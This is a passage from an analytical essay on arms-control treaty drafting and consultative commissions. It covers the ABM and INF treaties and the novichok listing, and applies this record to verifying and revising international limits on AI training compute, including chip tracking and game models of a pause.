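- **The broad reading** took them as the limit of the definition. A laser in orbit was not an interceptor, launcher or radar, so Article V did not apply to it. Only Agreed Statement D did, and that restricted deployment but not development or testing.
- **The narrow reading** took them as a description of the technology of 1972. A laser that shot down missiles was still a missile defence system, so Article V banned testing it in space. Statement D mattered only for fixed systems on land, which the parties could develop and test but not deploy without further agreement.

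*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper released by the CIA, makes the best argument for the broad reading, which is that Statement D, a separate statement about future systems, would be superfluous if Article II already covered them. That has some force, but negotiators often repeat a rule for emphasis, as New START's negotiators did in the clause on new kinds of weapon. The broad reading also had the odd result that the United States could not have tested a rocket interceptor in orbit but could have tested a laser there to do the same job. The narrow reading fits the treaty's purpose much better.

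Many senators objected to the new reading and to the president's claim that he could adopt it without them. The administration said it would keep its tests within the narrow reading anyway, and Congress withheld money for tests that went further. In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition, named after Senator Joe Biden, that the president interpret it as he and the Senate had jointly understood it at ratification. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

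The word "strategic" caused a separate dispute, because the treaty did not specify the speed or range at which a missile became strategic. Defences against shorter-range missiles were legal, but a good one might also stop a long-range missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* describes agreements that tried to draw the line with numbers but never took effect. Interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second would be exempt from the treaty if they were tested only against targets with speeds up to 5 kilometres a second and ranges up to 3,500 kilometres. Each country would still judge for itself whether its faster interceptors complied.

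Neither dispute ended the treaty. When the United States left in 2002, it wanted a national defence built from rocket interceptors and radars, both of which Article II had named thirty years earlier.

### Drones and blinding lasers

A definition can also cover a technology by accident. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The treaty banned any such vehicle that delivered weapons, took off from the ground and had a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1987 this described a well-known kind of missile, but by the 2010s it arguably also described the American Reaper, an armed drone that takes off from a runway and can fly well over 1,000 kilometres.

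Russia made this complaint about drones in 2014, as the United States was publishing its own charge against Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation*. DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reports that the State Department rejected it and two other Russian allegations. According to the Russian state outlet RT, the United States argued that a cruise missile makes a one-way trip, whereas a drone is meant to return.

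Russia's reading fit the wording of the definition, which does not mention one-way trips, but the American reading was closer to what the negotiators meant, since nobody in 1987 was trying to ban slow, reusable aircraft. The complaint was also convenient for Russia, which was accused of a more serious violation. Russia would have more trouble defending the long-range, one-way attack drones that it now launches at Ukraine from the ground. They seem to meet both the treaty's definition and the American test, so the old text would probably have banned them had the treaty survived.

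The ban on blinding lasers is much narrower. States adopted it on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to a convention on inhumane weapons, and 110 had ratified it by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. It covers only laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage sensors, even if this blinds someone as a side effect. The ban also wouldn't cover a weapon that blinded people with a bright light other than a laser.

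Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, but other governments were not interested. Renic, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross (2019), recounts that many dismissed the weapons as "science fiction". In early 1995 two models went on sale, which made the danger believable before any army depended on them. The United States cancelled its own programme that year. The ban's narrow wording probably also helped governments agree, because they could give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers they wanted. But the ban is weak evidence of what law can restrain, since few armies thought blinding lasers worth much.

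### Do neutral limits last longer?

Legal scholars disagree about which kind of drafting works better in war. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, notes that general principles, such as the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, apply to every new weapon without states having to consent again. But the principles are so ambiguous that they restrain little. The 1874 version of the ban on unnecessary suffering covered weapons "calculated to cause" it, while the English text of 1899 covered those "of a nature to cause" it, so lawyers could argue over whether the designer's intention mattered. States take more care over rules for particular weapons.

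Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, lists eight factors that affect whether a ban succeeds. CNAS (2022), an American research institute, summarises one of them as a narrow scope with a clear line between what states may and may not do. Matthijs Maas warns against "jumping the gun" by regulating technologies that people wrongly think are about to arrive. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* instead recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes, because definitions of cyber weapons keep shifting. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a ban on attacking hospitals' computers, for example, would apply whatever technology was used and still be narrow and clear.

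Comparing the chemical and biological conventions, which are still in force, with the lapsed nuclear treaties makes the case for neutral limits look stronger than it is, because the two groups differ in much more than drafting. The conventions ban whole classes of weapon that most major armies could do without, while the nuclear treaties mostly set ceilings on weapons that both rivals considered essential. A ceiling needs a unit to count, and nobody can count 700 "means of destroying a city" without deciding which machines qualify. Numerical limits therefore tend to be specific, and they would be fragile between great powers however well lawyers drafted them. SALT I and New START also had expiry dates, while the two conventions have none.

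Some technology-neutral limits have failed. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". This wording was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, but by the time the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing it. That year states also agreed to forbid bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which included aircraft. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities from the air.

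Neutral drafting would probably have saved few of the treaties that states have left more recently, because new technology seldom caused the withdrawals directly. Such drafting can affect how much a treaty restrains its parties while it lasts, but only if states are willing to sign. SALT I's negotiators deliberately left multiple warheads unlimited, and Canfil notes that governments sometimes push for wording that excludes technologies in which they expect to lead. Specific limits often reflect what the parties were unwilling to give up rather than what they failed to foresee. There is good evidence that neutral limits cover more new weapons, but poor evidence that neutrality makes them last longer.

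### A broad ban with a revisable list

States have combined bans on particular weapons with general principles since at least 1868, when the St Petersburg Declaration banned exploding projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes and condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". In the 1890s Britain made the dum-dum bullet, which the specific ban did not cover because it expanded inside the body without exploding. But British ministers struggled to answer the charge that it broke the declaration's spirit. In 1899 other states adopted a separate ban on expanding bullets, and Britain accepted it by 1907.

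Arden and Belmar could use the same method for the Heron. The main text would ban any device intended to find and destroy mobile missiles. An annex would list features that inspectors may check, such as wing length, engine type and explosive charge, and the two states could revise the annex without reopening the ban. If Belmar built a jet Heron, Arden could call it a violation at once and ask to add jet engines to the annex. They would still have to agree on how to treat fighter-bombers, preferably by naming the permitted types at the start.

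A ceiling could also combine the two approaches. A successor to New START might count any nuclear-armed system that can reach another continent, with an annex listing known types and how many warheads each counts as. That would have covered Poseidon and Burevestnik from their first day in service, so Russia might have refused to sign it.

A list can also displace the general rule, because officials come to treat anything not on it as legal. Kelle warns that lists are a limited way to put a general ban into practice, and urges the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to reaffirm the general purpose criterion. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapons exports, depends still more on its list because it covers eight categories of conventional arms and has no general clause for the rest. As soon as the treaty opened for signature, Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2013), in *Futureproofing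 Is Never Complete*, took up the problem of keeping it up to date with new weapons. An out-of-date list does less damage when a broad ban backs it, because states can still accuse one another of violations, although their inspectors will be looking for the wrong things.

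## Can standing commissions keep an agreement up to date?

Someone has to keep a revisable list up to date. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave this kind of work to consultative commissions, where officials from both sides met in private, usually in Geneva.

The United States and the Soviet Union created the first commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, and also used it for SALT I. Under the article, the commissioners were to "consider" compliance questions, changes in the strategic situation and proposals for amendments, but they were to "agree upon" only how and when to dismantle surplus weapons. Later commissions had wider powers. The INF Treaty's commission could agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The commissions for START I and New START could also change the treaties' protocols,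 which contain the technical detail, without ratification by either government, if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations".

None of the four commissions could change a treaty's main limits. Under all four treaties, an amendment had to enter into force the same way as the treaty itself, which in the United States normally means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If Arden and Belmar had a commission with New START's powers, it could redesign the form on which Belmar reports a scrapped missile, but it could not raise the ceiling from 100 missiles to 110. Each side also had a veto, since two parties cannot decide by majority vote.

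| Commission | Powers | Meetings | Main results | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SALT I, ABM) | Consider compliance questions and amendments; agree dismantling procedures (ABM Treaty, Article XIII) | At least twice a year from 1973; 55th session in 1997 | Dismantling procedures, 1974; definition of missile defence testing, 1978; 1997 agreements, never in force | United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
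| Special Verification Commission (INF) | Resolve compliance questions; agree measures to improve the treaty (Article XIII) | At either side's request; 30th session in 2016, 31st in 2017 | Arrangements for Soviet successor states; no progress on the 9M729 | Treaty ended in 2019 |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (START I) | The same, plus questions about new kinds of weapon (Article XV) and technical changes to protocols | At either side's request | Detailed procedures for inspections | Treaty expired in 2009 |
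| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | Similar (Article XII and protocol); technical changes to the protocol (Article XV) | Normally twice a year; none after October 2021 | Yearly arrangements for sharing missile-test data | Treaty expired in 2026 |

### A radar dispute in the 1970s

Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred both states from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, but did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking ballistic missiles as they fell towards a test range. The Soviet Union might have been starting to turn its air defences into missile defences, or it might have been using the radar to measure the tests, a use the treaty allowed.

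The United States asked for a special session of the commission and raised the matter early in 1975. According to a State Department account in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Soviet side denied testing any air-defence radar in this way, and the tracking stopped soon afterwards.

The commissioners then negotiated a definition, which both sides initialled and began using on 1 November 1978. In *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, the American commissioner (Buchheim, 1978) set out how it would apply to radars. It exempted those that only took measurements during weapons tests, but restricted where they could be placed. The most powerful phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, had to be at an agreed test range. Weaker ones could also measure long-range missiles at the places where test missiles landed. If a missile merely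 passed through a radar's field of view, that did not count as tracking.

This was a success, but a fairly easy one. The SA-5 would have needed much more work before it could stop a long-range missile, so the Soviet Union gave up little, and it may have finished its tests anyway. The Carter administration was trying to get SALT II through the Senate in 1979, so it had a reason to present the commission's record favourably. But the United States made concessions too. After the Soviet Union complained that weather shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, the United States cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

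Secrecy probably helped. The commission's rules let it publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up doubtful cases before outsiders declared them violations. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate talk of "cheating" in private but not in public. Both men were defending their own work, but a government finds it easier to stop a practice it has never been publicly accused of.

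The disadvantage was that the American public could not see how the commission had settled its cases. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, accused the Soviet Union of flagrant violations in *Reader's Digest*. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that people were more likely to believe a specific charge than a general assurance that all was well.

### The 1997 missile defence agreements

In late 1993 the same commission took on the harder problem of defences against regional, or "theatre", missiles. The United States had wanted better ones since Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. The ABM Treaty limited defences against "strategic" missiles but didn't define the word, and in 1972 the two sides had applied it to a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s China had a regional missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres, so a defence built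 to stop it might fall under the treaty.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States proposed to treat an interceptor as strategic only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. That was about the Chinese missile's top speed, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7. Russia wanted to judge interceptors by what they could do, tested or not, and to limit the interceptors' own speed to 3 kilometres a second. The US Army's main new interceptor, at about 2.8, would have met that limit, but two designs for the Navy would have exceeded it.

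By November 1995 the two sides had agreed on the slower interceptors but not on the faster ones. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin broke the deadlock in Helsinki in March 1997. They left interceptor speed unlimited, restricted the targets used in tests and banned theatre-defence interceptors in space. The commission completed the texts in August, according to its statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997), and the governments signed them on 26 September. Although both sides negotiated seriously, the update took nearly four years and required the two presidents to intervene.

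The package never took effect because of a dispute over ratification. It included a memorandum that made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty. The Clinton administration argued that it could approve the memorandum without the Senate, because the limits on missile defence stayed the same. Many members of Congress replied that new parties and redrawn borders changed the treaty's substance. In 1997 the Senate insisted on a say by attaching a condition to its approval of an unrelated change to the CFE Treaty. Clinton then promised to submit the whole package once Russia's parliament had approved START II. The parliament did so in April 2000, but Clinton never submitted the package. By then his administration was seeking larger changes to the treaty, to allow a national missile defence.

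Some senators who supported the ABM Treaty also wanted to vote on the memorandum, so the objection was partly one of principle. But the Senate had not asked to review the arrangements that let successor states take part in the INF Treaty. It probably treated the memorandum differently because many Republicans wanted to be rid of the ABM Treaty, and some hoped that a debate would reopen the whole subject. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* warned that the four other parties could outvote the United States. They could not have amended the treaty without American consent. A more realistic worry was that they could resist changes the United States wanted.

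The Senate had been much more relaxed in the 1970s. In 1974 the commission wrote procedures for scrapping old missile launchers, including a four-month deadline. Graybeal described them as legally binding, but the Senate did not vote on them because they set no new limits. The public could not read them because the Soviet Union had asked to keep them secret. A 1994 law required the Senate's consent for any "substantive" change to the ABM Treaty, but its drafters acknowledged that opinions differed on what was substantive. A commission can therefore use its power to make technical changes only while legislators accept the government's view of what is technical.

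### When one side will not cooperate

The INF Treaty let either party call a meeting of its commission, and in 2016 the United States called one over Russia's 9M729 missile. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the commission had not met for 13 years. Delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. Both sides raised their complaints but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

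A second session took place from 12 to 14 December 2017, although Russia's deputy foreign minister had warned that new American sanctions might derail it (TASS's *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017)). It did not settle the dispute either. The commissioners in the SA-5 case could negotiate over the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, but here the governments disagreed about how far a missile had flown, and the commission had no power to investigate or to rule against Russia.

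The United States had also waited a long time, calling a session of the INF commission more than three years after it first raised the 9M729 with Russia. It had taken the SA-5 radar to the earlier commission within about two years of first seeing the tests. Graybeal had advised raising doubts as soon as the facts were clear, because delay breeds suspicion. An earlier session would probably have changed little, though, since Russia was already denying the violation in other meetings.

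New START's commission last met in October 2021. Bloomberg (2022) reported that finding a place to meet became difficult because Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral after it joined the sanctions over Ukraine. The two sides agreed to meet in Cairo in late November 2022 to discuss restarting inspections. Russia called off the meeting the day before, according to *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022). At an Arms Control Association (2023) event, an American official called the cancellation a clear violation of the treaty. The commission was the proper place to raise such a complaint, but Russia would not attend.

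### Adding novichoks to the chemical weapons list

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to change its annexes on technical and administrative matters without ratifying the change at home, and no single member can veto it. A proposal goes first to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, and then to its executive council. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it counts as approved. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

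After the Salisbury poisoning, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its schedules for the first time. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the decision.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Nerve agent attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 |
| United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two chemical families | 16 October 2018 |
| Director-general circulates an evaluation | 14 December 2018 |
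| Executive council recommends the change | 14 January 2019 |
| One member objects | Within 90 days |
| Conference adopts the change by consensus | 27 November 2019 |
| Change takes effect | 7 June 2020 |

The change took effect almost 20 months after the proposal and 27 months after the attack. The last stage alone takes 180 days from the official notice to members. Without one member's objection, the change could have taken effect in about October 2019. The objection delayed it by roughly eight months but could not stop it.

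That member was presumably Russia. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia opposed the change at first but relented after making its own proposal, which the conference also adopted by consensus. Russia may have relented partly because it could have lost a vote. It also gave up little by agreeing, since the convention already banned these chemicals as weapons, whether or not they were listed.

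The convention has close to 200 members, so most of them can outvote a few that object. In a treaty between two rivals, neither can outvote the other. They could agree that technical changes take effect unless one side objects within 90 days. This would prevent delay through neglect, but either side could still block a change by objecting.

### Do commissions prolong agreements?

The best evidence comes from the Standing Consultative Commission, because its basic powers stayed the same while governments changed. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes it as particularly active under Jimmy Carter and heavily downplayed during Ronald Reagan's first term. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*, the commission's members still signed two "common understandings" during Reagan's presidency, one on the ABM Treaty and one on reducing the risk of nuclear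 war.

But the United States did not want to bargain over the most serious dispute, the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* shows that American delegates to the treaty's third five-yearly review had instructions to record their position on the main compliance issues and "refrain from entering into negotiations". This was reasonable if the radar was a clear violation, since the United States had no reason to offer the Soviet Union concessions for obeying the treaty, but it meant the commission could do little except hear the complaint again.

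Budlong finds that long-lasting agreements tend to have a body for settling disputes, but this does not show that these bodies make agreements last, because states that get on well are more likely both to create one and to keep their treaties. New START's numerical limits also outlasted its commission's final meeting by more than four years, apparently because both governments still found them useful.

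A commission may still prolong a treaty that both governments want to keep. In 1975 the United States had several complaints besides the SA-5 radar, including unexplained new silos, and newspapers were already reporting violations. The commission helped establish that the silos were launch-control centres. Without it, the two governments could have used ordinary diplomacy, but with no regular meetings or agreed rule of privacy. The complaints might then have piled up until one government had to act on them in public. When the United States called a meeting of the INF commission in 2016, it had already been accusing Russia in public for more than two years.

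## What does this record imply for agreements limiting AI?

Vaynman and Volpe end their study of 24 weapons technologies with a bleak forecast about AI. They expect military AI systems to look much like civilian ones, because any sign of a system's purpose will be hidden in its code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell the two apart. Because AI is also spreading through armed forces and economies, this access could expose weapons and products far outside the agreement. These two problems put AI in the dead zone with cyber weapons and drones, and Vaynman and Volpe call the resulting obstacles insurmountable.

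The forecast applies most directly to limits on military uses. If Arden and Belmar agreed not to let AI choose bombing targets, Arden's inspectors would have to read Belmar's military software. If they instead agreed that no army or company may build an AI model above a certain size, inspectors would need to know only how much computing went into the model, not what it was for. They would still have to distinguish a forbidden project from the many lawful uses of the same machines, in buildings full of commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's results provide little evidence about whether that is possible, because they left microprocessors and other components out of their data.

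### Why proposals count chips

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and most proposals would cap that number, for example at 10^25. Size is only a rough proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it partly because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule.

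A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory onwards, since few companies make them, instead of searching for secret data centres. Those may be hard to find, especially as developers learn to train one model across many scattered sites. Inspectors could start at once by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leaves. Future chips could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would limit how far the chip could be from that server. A state could fake the answers if it extracted the chip's secret key.

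A verifier can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose "compute accounting", where compute means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. A data centre would keep a register of its chips' work, let a verifier check it, and show that the unexplained hours of chip use are too few to carry out a violation.

Suppose Belmar has one data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days, or 8 per cent of a year. If the verifier can account for 95 per cent of the year's work, the remaining 5 per cent is too little for a secret run of that size. But if Belmar has ten such data centres and can train across all of them, the verifier can rule out such a run only if the unexplained share is below 0.8 per cent.

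### Can a state prove compliance without revealing its models?

The simplest way to check the register is to run a sample of the declared work again and compare the results. The verifier would need the model, data and code, which a company or an army wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit is "a tall order".

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to look for ways around this problem. They divide verification into showing that declared work follows the rules and showing that there is no undeclared work. They describe six methods, each of which could in principle do both alone.

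| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | A state may not trust whoever supplied the chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work done, while secure computers re-run samples | Needs trusted computers and has unsolved technical problems |
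| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The taps and sensors work on the same principle as the X-ray scanner used under the INF Treaty, which collected only what inspectors needed to answer one question. In another of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, which resembles the scanner even more closely, inspectors would let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside link would be fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow for the group to join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the site but would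 never see any code.

Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But in Coe and Vaynman's terms, access creates the tradeoff between transparency and security, so relying on it more would make that tradeoff harder. Until the devices work, a state would have to choose between letting foreigners into its data centres and relying on spies and whistleblowers.

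Even the locations of data centres may be sensitive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. A government that took this threat seriously would worry that declaring its data centres gave its rivals a list of targets. Chips that reported only their general location would reduce the danger, though large data centres are probably hard to hide anyway.

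### A cap that loosens by itself

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that AI models would keep improving even under a cap on training compute set below current practice, because developers would find better algorithms and training data. To hold capability constant, the cap has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms become *r* times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 operations must shrink to 10^25/*r*^*t* after *t* years.

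| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 3 years | Cap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 5 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^21 |

These rates are illustrative, and small errors in them compound. If negotiators expected algorithmic efficiency to double each year and it tripled instead, the cap would be 3.4 times too high after three years and 7.6 times too high after five.

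A falling cap also makes cheating harder to detect. If the cap fell to a third of its level each year, Belmar's 10,000 chips would need 29 days for a forbidden run in the first year but only 26 hours three years later. The verifier would then have to account for all but 0.3 per cent of the chips' work that year. Belmar could also spread the run over 29 days using only about 370 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so within three years the forbidden run could be too small for those methods.

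Cheaper chips increase the number of companies and states that can afford to break a cap, but unlike better algorithms, they do not let a more capable model under it. Suppose a run of 10^25 operations costs $50 million, the price of an operation halves every year, and better algorithms cut the number of operations needed by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could match the original model for about $230,000. The cost would have fallen 216-fold, but the compute needed would have fallen only 27-fold. A regulator who mistook the fall in cost for the fall in compute would set the cap at 4.6 × 10^22 operations, one-eighth of the correct level.

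### Who would revise the threshold?

A consultative commission is the obvious body to lower the cap, but it would need more power than such commissions usually have. New START's commission could make technical changes without ratification only if they did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. Cutting a training cap by two-thirds plainly would affect them, so an American president might need the Senate's consent every year. The process would probably also be too slow. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost 20 months to add novichoks to a list, even though they could outvote objectors. In that time, algorithms that triple in efficiency each year would become about six times as efficient.

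Arden and Belmar could avoid yearly negotiations by writing the cuts into the treaty. The cap would fall by two-thirds each year unless both agreed otherwise, so the limit would keep working even if they deadlocked. If the cap stayed fixed until both agreed to lower it, either state could loosen the limit by refusing to meet.

An agreement limiting AI would still require someone to measure how fast algorithms were improving. Companies keep their best methods secret, and a state that has found a better one gains by not reporting it. Inspectors who count chips would not notice the improvement, because the state could use it to train an unusually capable model without exceeding the legal limit on compute.

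Finke considers banning dangerous capabilities directly, such as a system's ability to copy itself or carry out cyber attacks without help. A treaty could combine such a ban with a compute cap in a revisable annex, as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists of specific chemicals. But Finke points out that nobody knows how to define capability levels that would hold up if developers tried to get around them.

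### Why a pause may weaken with time

A complete pause in building stronger models would avoid the need to keep adjusting a cap. But Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause can also weaken, even if both countries comply and neither gains on the other. Countries keep adding chips during the pause to serve their customers, so a country that cheats in the second year has more compute available than if it had cheated in the first.

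Gan's main example has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The argument goes as follows:

1. Installed compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so the capacity for research doubles only every twelve.
2. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, which at first supply 81 per cent of its progress. It has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.
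3. After a year of mutual pause, the follower is as far behind as before. But with more compute, it could now catch up in 8.6 months if it cheated. After two years it could do so in 5.7.
4. The leader has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, so it needs more intensive monitoring to deter the follower.
5. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. Once the cost exceeds that gain, the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

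In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if its rival finds out in time the race resumes and it gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay if the chance of timely discovery, *p*, satisfies

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*

which requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent. If monitoring produces findings at random at a rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and each gains 1.5 from the pause, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the country has at least 6.9 months to respond.

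| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before it ends, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree.

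When rivals are closer, the follower can catch up sooner. At the start, a follower with the leader's compute but still six months behind in capability would need 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12. The example requires at least 6.9 months, so the pause could begin only if monitoring were cheaper.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took several other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that every finding is true and that the other country restarts immediately. If that country takes two months to restart, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Gan gives a follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a cheating leader. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

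The most questionable assumption in Gan's model may be that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's own calibration, the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after restarting on schedule. The model also treats cheating as deterred once monitoring makes it unprofitable. Monitoring just good enough to do that would still let 68 per cent of attempts succeed, and a government that regarded one success as a catastrophe would demand far better monitoring.

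Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring, but Gan explicitly leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a state's security. Including that harm would probably make cooperation end sooner, because the model requires more monitoring as the pause goes on, and closer inspection usually reveals more.

Gan also assumes that compute will keep growing, though a treaty could limit that growth. If the two countries stopped adding chips as well as pausing research, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink during the pause. It would also start out longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes that the follower's compute grows while it catches up. But both countries would give up the commercial services those chips could have provided, which may be why proposals usually cap training and not the number of chips.

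### Outsiders and exit

Gan's game has only two players, but Finke considers a training cap that China and NATO members have signed while weaker states with some ability to build advanced AI remain outside. Over the agreement's five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

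Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because governments will disagree about how dangerous AI is, and an independent body might be stricter or laxer than they would accept. That is sensible, but working out when to raise the cap is the wrong first task for the organisation, because better algorithms would already be making the cap less restrictive.

Under Finke's proposal, a party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke based this period on a scenario in which an outsider has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, the outsider might finish while the signatories were still bound. Four months would not be unusual, since New START required only three.

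The calculation depends on outsiders needing to build a new data centre. If the parties lowered the cap to keep capability constant, then after three years an outsider could reach that capability with a few hundred chips, and might already have a suitable building. Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster if smaller data centres were enough. A short notice period also favours whichever signatory can restart its research more quickly, since the limits would end for both on the same day.

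Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor precedent because it let any party end it on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan did. The escalator clause in the London treaty may be a better one. If an outsider trained an AI model above the agreed cap, the signatories could raise the cap together without ending the agreement. But as in the 1930s, an outsider could then push the signatories into building more against one another.

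Finke warns that under the fixed term, companies that expect the agreement to lapse could spend its final years preparing to expand. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the world would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. Developers could then make up for much of the delay very quickly.

### Is the comparison with nuclear weapons useful?

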